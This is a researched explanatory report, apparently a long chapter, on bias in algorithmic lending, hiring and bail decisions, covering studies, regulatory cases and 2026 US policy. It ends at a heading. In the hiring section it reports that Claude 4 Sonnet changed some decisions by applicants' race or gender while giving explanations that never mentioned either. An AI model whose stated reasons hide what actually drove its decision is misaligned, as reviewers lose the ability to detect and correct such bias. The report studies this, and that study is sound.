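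The published version is less favorable to the online lenders. It puts the total cost at more than $450 million a year and finds that their gaps on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans were similar to those of other lenders. Their gaps were smaller than other lenders' on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which serves many borrowers with small down payments, for loans made from 2009 to 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Removing the loan officer seems to have helped on FHA loans but made little difference on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans.

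An algorithm could produce such gaps without any data on race. The researchers suggested that lenders charge more where they face little competition, or to people who seem unlikely to shop around. If those people are disproportionately Black or Latino, software that sets the most profitable price for each customer will charge those groups more.

Interest rates are also only part of a mortgage's price, so a gap in rates alone doesn't establish a gap in what people paid. Borrowers can pay "discount points", an upfront fee, in return for a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo, in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), had data on rates, points and other fees for FHA loans. They too found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher rates, but these borrowers also paid less in points, which offset the difference. Lenders offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points, and borrowers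 chose differently among them, perhaps because some had less cash. The result applies most directly to Bartlett's findings on FHA loans.

### Who gains from a better model

Lenders have increasingly replaced simple models of loan default with machine learning, which can pick up more complicated patterns. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tarun Ramadorai and Ansgar Walther trained both kinds of model on about nine million US mortgages issued from 2009 to 2013 to see who would benefit from the change.

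A more precise model keeps the average predicted risk about the same but spreads individual predictions further apart, so some borrowers gain and others lose. Suppose an old model predicts a 5% risk of default for each of 50 White and 50 Black borrowers. A new model then predicts a 3% risk for 60 of these borrowers and an 8% risk for the other 40.

| | Risk now 3% | Risk now 8% | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
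| White borrowers | 35 | 15 | 4.5% |
| Black borrowers | 25 | 25 | 5.5% |
| All | 60 | 40 | 5% |

If interest rates follow predicted risk, 70% of the White borrowers in this example will pay less than before, but only half of the Black borrowers will. This gap between the two groups did not exist before, and it can arise even if the model predicts every borrower's risk correctly.

Fuster and his colleagues found in mortgage data that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from lenders' use of machine learning. In a simulated competitive market, the machine learning model slightly increased the number of people who could get a loan and slightly narrowed the racial gaps in approval. But it widened the differences in interest rates, both between groups and within them.

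The researchers considered two explanations. The new model might have inferred borrowers' race from other data, or it might have fitted the link between ordinary financial data and default more flexibly. Most of the change came from flexibility, so removing proxies for race would have done little to prevent it. However, the prices were simulated, and the researchers could train their models only on people who had already received mortgages.

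### What an algorithm cannot know

A credit score can be less reliable for some groups because their files contain less information. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson used credit records for about 50 million Americans and found that scores were roughly 5% to 10% less accurate at predicting default for minority and lower-income borrowers than for others. Some of these borrowers had thin files, with few accounts and a short history, so one missed payment could strongly affect their scores.

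To see the harm, imagine a group in which half the people have a 4% risk of default and half have a 16% risk, and a lender that approves anyone below 8%. With full credit files, the lender could tell the two halves apart and would approve the safer one. If the files are so thin that everyone in the group looks the same, the best estimate for each person is the average, 10%, and the lender refuses them all. That estimate is correct for the group as a whole, so a check of the average prediction would find nothing wrong. (With a threshold of 12%, the lender would approve them all, including the half who probably should not have borrowed.)

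Blattner and Nelson tested whether a different model could fix the problem, for example one that considered whether a person belonged to a protected group. Changing the model made little difference because most of the noise was in the credit reports. No formula can distinguish between two people with identical files. A lender could relax the threshold for people with thin files, but in the example it would then lend to the riskier half as well.

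The researchers built a model of the mortgage market and estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the disparity in approval rates for disadvantaged groups. They had to infer how rejected applicants would have repaid, partly from their record on other loans, and no one has observed the effect in practice. Lenders might get closer to equal precision by using more data, such as rent payments or the flow of money through a bank account, but applicants would lose some privacy.

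### The Apple Card and Earnest

Regulators can demand the records that outside researchers lack. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, reported similar gaps. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

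The department analyzed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 applicants in New York and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. It found no unlawful discrimination, either intentional or through disparate impact. Where spouses had received different terms, the bank could cite differences in their credit scores, debts, income or payment history. Spouses who share finances do not necessarily share a credit record, though many people had assumed they did. Someone who mainly uses a spouse's card as an authorized user may build a weaker record, and the law does not require a lender to treat her like the account holder.

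The department did fault the bank's customer service and its lack of transparency, which had left applicants unable to understand its decisions and quick to distrust them. The investigation is strong evidence about one product in one state. It also shows that a lawful model can reproduce an older disadvantage, because a woman whose household borrowed in her husband's name may still get a lower credit limit.

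In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell. According to her office, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate of borrowers from each applicant's college, which lowered the scores of Black and Hispanic applicants more often than those of White applicants. A graduate with a good job and a clean record could lose points because other borrowers from the same college had defaulted.

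The office also alleged that Earnest automatically refused applicants who were not citizens and had no green card, trained models on arbitrary decisions by its staff, and failed to test the models for disparate impact. The settlement requires the company to set up written controls over its models and test the models regularly. No court ruled on the allegations, and the settlement doesn't establish how many people would have received a loan or a better rate from a different model.

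The New York investigation compared outcomes across hundreds of thousands of applications, while the Massachusetts case was mostly about particular inputs and the lack of testing. Before launch, a developer could have questioned the college default rate just by asking whether it described the applicant or only other people.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

Many lenders buy credit scores from another company, which makes it harder to say who made the decision. After a lender in Germany refused a woman a loan, she asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

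The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument on December 7, 2023. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. The court held that producing a score is such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. The court reasoned that the applicant would otherwise have no effective protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency that calculated it would have no duty to explain it.

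The ruling does not ban credit scores, since the law allows exceptions, and it does not apply if the lender gives the score little weight. In February 2025, the same court ruled in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. Stewart argues that even a clear explanation has limits. An applicant told that she had an "insufficient credit history" still cannot check whether the assessment was right or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

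### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can often build several models that predict default about equally well but reject different people. Before launch, they can therefore search for a less discriminatory model. They train many candidates, check their accuracy on past cases held back from training, compare approval rates between groups, and look for a candidate that reduces the gap without losing accuracy.

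Suppose two models each screen 1,000 past applicants, 500 from group X and 500 from group Y. Of these, 100 would default, 40 in group X and 60 in group Y. Model A relies heavily on the length of a person's credit history, and model B on the cash flowing through their bank account.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters rejected, X / Y | 25 / 45 | 30 / 40 |
| Good borrowers rejected, X / Y | 25 / 105 | 60 / 70 |
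| Total rejected, X / Y | 50 / 150 | 90 / 110 |
| Approval rate, X / Y | 90% / 70% | 82% / 78% |
| Correct decisions overall | 84% | 84% |

Each model rejects 70 of the 100 people who would default and 130 who would have repaid. If the loans are alike, the lender earns the same with either model. But group Y's approval rate is 78% of group X's under model A and 95% under model B. A developer who looked only at accuracy could pick model A without knowing that model B existed.

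Choosing model B does hurt some people in group X. It rejects 35 more good borrowers in that group than model A does, and 35 fewer in group Y. A group X borrower could fairly ask why she lost her loan. The answer would have to be that model A made most of its mistakes on group Y, rejecting 24% of that group's good borrowers but only 5% of group X's.

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers begin by comparing different types of model, not just different settings of one type. The researchers present this as a cheap option for lenders with few resources, and they tested it on US mortgage data from 2021. The public version of those data records whether lenders approved applications, not whether borrowers repaid, so it cannot show which model predicts default best. Most of the researchers work for the National Fair Housing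 Alliance, which campaigns for searches for less discriminatory algorithms. They also report that an earlier project by the group reduced racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13% without making the system less accurate. That project used a different technique, which builds fairness into training.

A lender searching for a less discriminatory model can find one that looks fair and accurate on the data used to build it but does worse on new applicants. For this reason, *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, 2025) concludes that no purely numerical definition will work, and that the legal test has to be whether the lender's search was reasonable. Lenders also do not know how the people they rejected would have repaid, so real tests have gaps that the table above does not show.

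In practice, candidate models are seldom exactly equal in accuracy. The online lending company Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model for fairness. The firm found lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified an alternative model that it considered less discriminatory. Upstart objected that the alternative was less accurate, and when the final report came out in 2024, the two sides were at an impasse over how small a loss of accuracy should count as no loss. Someone has to set that threshold, and lenders and civil rights groups have opposing interests in where it is set.

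### US policy in late 2026

Disparate-impact law gave American lenders a reason to search for fairer models, because they could lose a lawsuit if one existed. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, reported that its own examiners had used freely available software to find alternatives to lenders' scoring models. These alternatives appeared to reduce disparities and predict about as well.

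Fifteen months later, under a new administration, the bureau reversed its position. In April, the CFPB issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), declaring that the 1974 law against discrimination in lending does not authorize disparate-impact liability. It also deleted a passage warning that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged because of their effects. Intentional discrimination remains illegal.

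The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws whose text refers to the effects of an action. The bureau's main argument is that the lending law has no such language. Since 1977, regulators had relied on the law's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. Opponents reply that the text supports such claims, and that Congress, regulators and courts have long read it that way. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

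The old rule's effect on lenders is also disputed. The CFPB worried that fear of liability would lead lenders to consider race or sex when designing their policies, and that uncertainty would deter them from trying new methods. A search for a less discriminatory model uses data on protected groups to choose between candidate models, even if the chosen model doesn't use them. Supporters see this as picking the fairer of two neutral rules, while critics see it as a decision influenced by race.

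Models A and B are equally profitable, so the lender has no commercial reason to pay for a search or to prefer model B. One industry group told the bureau that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy people and to drop policies that get in the way. That is plausible when a fairer model also finds more good customers, but it doesn't hold for models A and B.

The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other plaintiffs had sued in May. The NFHA argues in *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB and Acting Director Vought* (2026) that lenders may now use models that needlessly exclude creditworthy people without having to adopt fairer ones. Two of the plaintiffs are companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. BLDS sells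 statistical analysis to banks and other clients, and SolasAI develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026).

The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, and that the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. The case will probably reach the Supreme Court, and the conservative majority may well side with the bureau, according to the blog. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed a separate challenge on October 29, according to Rouzer.

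The Department of Justice reached the same conclusion as the CFPB in a June opinion, *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims but continue to pursue intentional discrimination in lending (Husch Blackwell, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*, 2026).

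Mortgages have a further protection, because the Fair Housing Act covers home loans and the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015. In January 2026, the housing department proposed withdrawing its regulations on such claims. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that this would leave judges to work out the test without those regulations. But an agency cannot overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the statute. People refused a credit card or a student loan have no equivalent protection under federal law.

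States can still enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Lenders are also contesting some state rules. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

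## Controlled experiments on hiring tools

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes software that a team at Amazon began building in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realized that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models gave lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. They gave higher ratings to résumés with verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

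The engineers edited the programs to ignore the terms they had found, but they could not rule out that the models would pick up other proxies. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. It isn't clear that the software kept any woman from being hired. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the ratings but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

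### Testing a model with two names

Researchers who cannot inspect a hiring model, as Amazon's engineers could inspect theirs, can use a correspondence test. They submit applications that are identical except for one signal, such as the applicant's name. If the answers consistently differ, the signal must be the reason. This avoids the main weakness of the loan studies, whose applicants differed in ways the data did not record.

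Economists developed the method to test employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to companies in Boston and Chicago, and reported in 2004 that those with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In a much larger experiment published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the callback rate by 2.1 percentage points.

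Researchers now test language models with invented job applications. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to whether an applicant should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one.

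Any gap comes from the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, only the White-named applicant got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.1% of all pairs, so the rate of yes answers was 2.1 percentage points higher for White names, close to the gap that Kline and his colleagues found among employers. The table gives the same counts for some of the other models. Its last column adds up the pairs with different answers, whichever applicant got the yes.

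| Model | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Advantage of White names (points) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.1 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 381 | 527 | −0.6 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.0 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.2 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.1 | 7.4% |
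| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | −0.7 | 2.3% |

All 13 models released in 2024 or later either showed no clear racial gap or favored Black names. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.9 points, while most later models favored women, one by 5.8 points.

The average racial gap can hide many arbitrary decisions. GPT-oss-120b had no significant gap, but in almost 12% of pairs it accepted one applicant and rejected the other. Because it accepted only 13% of applicants overall, nearly half of those it accepted were in a pair where the other applicant was rejected. Gemma-4-31B split far fewer pairs but had a small, statistically significant gap in favor of Black names, so a bias audit that compared only average acceptance rates would rate GPT-oss-120b as fairer.

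The names may not have caused all of these split answers. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models used to search for résumés can react just as strongly to edits that have nothing to do with race or gender. Language models can also give different answers to the same request. Gao and colleagues used settings meant to prevent this, but a researcher would have to submit each application twice, unchanged, to know how much of the variation comes from the name. An applicant who loses an interview because of a trivial edit is no better off than one who loses it because of a name.

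### Why the studies disagree

Earlier studies found mixed results. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. The models favored female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases, according to the summary in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). The other cases did not necessarily favor men, since a comparison can also show no clear difference. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) asked a GPT model to score about 361,000 résumés. It gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men, but the differences were only about 1% to 2%.

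These two studies tested different kinds of model on different tasks. Developers also give language models safety training after the initial training on text, partly to discourage discriminatory answers. Gao and colleagues suggest that this training at first overcorrected for bias and that developers have since become better at it. Their results fit that explanation but don't test it, because only one of their models dates from 2023 and they did not compare any model before and after safety training.

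Results can conflict even for a single version of a model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé studies of the same 2023 release of ChatGPT. One found extensive gender and racial bias. The other found neither, but found that the model treated applicants differently based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

Results also depend on what the model is asked. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was 1.9 points more likely to recommend interviewing a woman than an otherwise identical man. When Keita and colleagues asked the same model to estimate a salary, its average estimate was $899 higher for the male version of a résumé. They created 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and tested five models, each in two recruiting roles. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 2.8%.

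However, besides changing names and pronouns, the researchers had added stereotyped wording, so that a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". When they gave both versions the same wording, the male name and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four in the role of a senior expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from how the résumés described people. Real résumés may contain such differences, but a study that changes both wording and names can't be compared directly with one that changes only names.

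### Realistic prompts

A common remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, which almost eliminated bias when the rest of the prompt was simple. They then added details that an employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With a description of Meta, one open model's gap in favor of Black applicants grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

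The effect was hard to predict. The gaps in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini disappeared when the researchers asked for written reasoning before the decision, but returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever bias appeared, it favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about valuing diversity from Meta's description made little difference, though they had seemed a likely cause.

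For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the researchers changed the applicant's apparent race or gender. None of its explanations mentioned either, so a recruiter who reviewed these decisions one at a time would have seen plausible reasons and no sign of the problem.

Deleting names would not completely fix the problem either. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership in an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The models favored applicants from the historically Black colleges. A college can indicate things other than race, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race.

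To do this, they compared the model's internal activity when it processed otherwise similar texts about Black and White people, and found the pattern that distinguished the two. They then shifted that part of the activity to a neutral midpoint whenever the model ran. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5, though some models lost a little general ability. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so an employer that rents a closed commercial model would need the developer to apply it.

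The experiment was still simpler than real hiring. The prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and the real résumés all came from information technology. But bias reappeared under slightly more realistic conditions, which is a good reason for deployers to test with their own prompts and job advertisements.

### Résumés written by the model that reads them

Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and employers use similar models to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, examined whether this gives some applicants an advantage. They took 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI became common, had seven models produce new versions, and asked the models to choose between versions.

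Most of the models favored their own versions over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. Models were less consistent when they compared their own text with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favored its own, while GPT-4o had no consistent preference.

The researchers then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who had written their own résumés. The advantage was greatest in business fields such as sales and accounting. The simulated applicants differed only in their writing, so writing style might matter less in a real applicant pool, where qualifications also vary. The advantage would disappear if every applicant used the employer's model.

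Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced its preference for its own writing over human writing by 17% to 63%. An audit that compares only men with women or Black with White applicants could miss this problem, because applicants who wrote their own résumés or used a different AI product are not a protected group.

### From a model to a product

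A correspondence test can prove that a name changed a model's output under the test's conditions, but it doesn't show how a commercial hiring product treats people. The vendor may remove names, use its own instructions, or have the model extract skills for another program to score. None of these experiments could settle Derek Mobley's allegation that Workday's software discriminates.

A gap measured at one pass rate may be larger, smaller or reversed at another. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants in the test by Gao and colleagues, whereas an employer with 1,000 applications and 50 interview slots can accept only 5%. Recruiters may then follow or overrule the tool's recommendation. At the Barcelona agency that Galdón-Clavell audited, analysts also chose the search terms, so a test of the search software alone would have missed a stage at which people could lose out.

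The method's main strength is that the two applications are identical apart from the signal, but this means the test can't detect bias that works through the rest of the résumé. A tool that penalizes gaps in employment would treat a man and a woman with the same gap equally and pass the test. It could still reject more women if more women had taken time off to raise children. The test also doesn't measure whether high scorers turn out to be good employees.

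Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied a product whose results could not have depended on applicants' names. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how other people played. The company gave the researchers its records for 2018 to 2022 and had no power to veto their findings.

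Among applicants who reported their race, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the rule is meant to apply to each job separately, and 10.6% of the positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. The company had tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Bommasani and colleagues note that official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to let vendors pool positions and employers, which would hide such gaps.

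### A field experiment with an AI interviewer

Controlled experiments on real applicants are rare, and the largest one on hiring reported benefits. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. From March to June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start of the call that it was an AI, and it followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardized test before deciding whether to make an offer.

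Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% got offers, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, a relative increase of 12%. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month, partly because more of them got offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were still 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be employed a month later, so the additional hires do not seem to have been a worse match. According to the abstract of the September 2026 revision, hired workers were also no less productive.

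The company's recruiters had mostly expected the AI interviews to be worse. In the transcripts, the AI covered more topics on average and drew out more of the information recruiters use in their decisions. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI. In a survey completed by only 14% of those invited, 3.3% of people in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% in the human group.

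About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the AI had technical problems in 7% of cases. An employer would need another way to interview these people, or it could lose some of them for reasons unrelated to the job.

The experiment changed who asked the questions, so it is not evidence that software should score the answers. Recruiters also evaluated human interviews they had conducted themselves, but took no part in the AI interviews they reviewed. Some of the difference could come from separating interviewing from evaluation, which a company could also do with human interviewers.

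The setting was also unusual. The recruiter had a steady supply of vacancies, so it could make an offer to anyone who met its standard, and the additional offers did not have to come at another applicant's expense. The jobs were entry-level and paid about $280 to $435 a month. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that the technology is probably best suited to structured, high-volume hiring. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

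### When many employers use one vendor

Tests of a single decision don't measure another risk, that of many employers using the same tool. Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects 20% of them. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model with the same threshold, they all reject the same 20%. The average applicant gets two rejections in both cases, but the shared model concentrates the rejections on one group of people.

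The contrast is smaller for competitive jobs. If each of ten employers rejects 80% of applicants, about 11% would be rejected by all ten if the decisions were independent, compared with 80% if the employers shared a model.

Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar systems "algorithmic monoculture". *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who received one rejection after another and eventually learned that all the companies had used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently detected signs of his mental health condition and lowered his score.

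Neither extreme in the calculation is realistic. Human recruiters value many of the same qualifications, and *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that they can share prejudices too, so their decisions were never independent. Employers also have vacancies to fill. In the model in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), companies take turns hiring the best remaining candidate on their list. A shared list then determines who comes last, but the number of people left without a job depends on how many jobs there are. Kleinberg and Raghavan also showed that companies can together hire worse people by using a shared algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each company's own judgment, because they all make the same mistakes.

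Bommasani and colleagues used pymetrics records to measure rejections across 156 employers. On average, the models declined to recommend 41.8% of applications, and an applicant without a recommendation was unlikely to get any human attention. Of people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation at all. If every position had rejected 41.8% of applicants and the decisions had been independent, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. That is only about 20 people, whereas the figure for four applications is based on more than 35,000 applicants.

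A few of these employers used the same model, but most used different ones. The models' decisions were still linked because pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone for most of a year.

The researchers could not tell whether the people every model rejected would have been good at the jobs. They compared the records with the callbacks in the experiment by Kline and his colleagues, where several employers rejected the same applicant about as often as they would have if they had decided independently. But that experiment used invented applicants made about equally appealing. Real applicants differ more, and human recruiters would probably reject some of them repeatedly too. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much of the pattern the shared vendor caused.

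Applying more widely would have helped. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. When the researchers limited applicants to jobs connected to the ones they had sought, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

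Using several vendors may not solve the problem if they all build on the same language model or train on the same data. American regulators would also have trouble detecting it. Large companies report the makeup of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission each year, but those reports contain only totals for each employer, so they can't show that every employer rejected the same person.

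## Trials that compare decisions with and without an algorithm

An automated system can make many mistakes and still leave people better off if the decisions it replaced were worse. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes American criminal courts as inconsistent, often mistaken and unequal in their effects even without algorithms. Two judges may treat the same kind of defendant very differently, and one judge may treat similar cases differently from day to day. In one study, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting which defendants will misbehave before trial, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

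Human error is a good reason to compare software with people, but software won't necessarily do better. In Michigan, unemployment fraud findings made by software alone were wrong far more often than findings that involved a person. Fair comparisons are hard to make because some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can find out whether he would have returned to court.

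### Bail in New York City

Jon Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three colleagues found a way around this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a model on past New York City cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, the risk that judges were required to consider under state law. They could check its predictions only for defendants whom judges had released. Their solution relied on some judges releasing more people than others, and on the courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random.

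Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 15 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 fail to appear. The researchers then use the model to pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and count them as jailed. They know whether each of those 10 appeared, because the lenient judge released all 90. If 6 of the 10 failed to appear, the remaining 80 include 9 failures, compared with the strict judge's 12. Following the model would therefore jail as many people as the strict judge did and prevent more failures to appear.

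This method can't test what would happen if the model freed people whom even lenient judges had jailed. For their best-known results, the researchers applied the model to all defendants and estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. Narayanan recounts that in one simulation crime, which here mainly means failing to appear in court, fell by up to 24.7% without more people being jailed, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% without more crime, while racial disparities also fell. The gains would be smaller if judges had noticed warning signs missing from the records. No judge used the model, so the simulation estimates what could happen if courts followed it exactly.

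### A randomized trial with one judge

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested how a real judge uses a risk score, in a trial they described as the first of its kind in criminal justice. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or to require cash bail. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates scores from a person's age and criminal history for the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation, and the judge saw both in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

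*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the first 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Judge without scores | Judge with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and formula agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |

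The judge agreed with the formula slightly more often after seeing its recommendation, but required cash bail at almost the same rate.

The researchers could not observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but random assignment let them measure the effect of the scores anyway. The two halves of the trial should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Any of them who did not get one must have received cash bail unnecessarily. So

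change in unnecessary bail = *N*₀ − *N*₁,

where *N*₀ and *N*₁ are the shares of people who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble, without and with the scores. If *N*₀ is 60% and *N*₁ is 59%, the scores caused unnecessary bail for an additional 1% of people, even though nobody can identify them. The other kind of mistake, giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, is directly visible.

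By this method, the scores made no statistically significant difference to the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The researchers also estimated how the formula would have performed if it had decided alone. No cases in the trial were decided that way, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even at best, the formula would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. For violent crime, the judge's decisions were better if an unnecessary bail order is at least about a third as bad as a missed crime. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024 that newer models have since surpassed, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information.

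These results conflict with the New York simulation less than they seem to. Kleinberg and his colleagues compared their model with judges at the same rate of jailing. The Dane County formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge required it in about 25%, so the formula would probably have produced more unnecessary bail even if it had ranked people as well as the judge did. The formula was also much simpler than the New York model. The results come from one judge in one county, and other judges might respond differently.

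### When judges depart from the score

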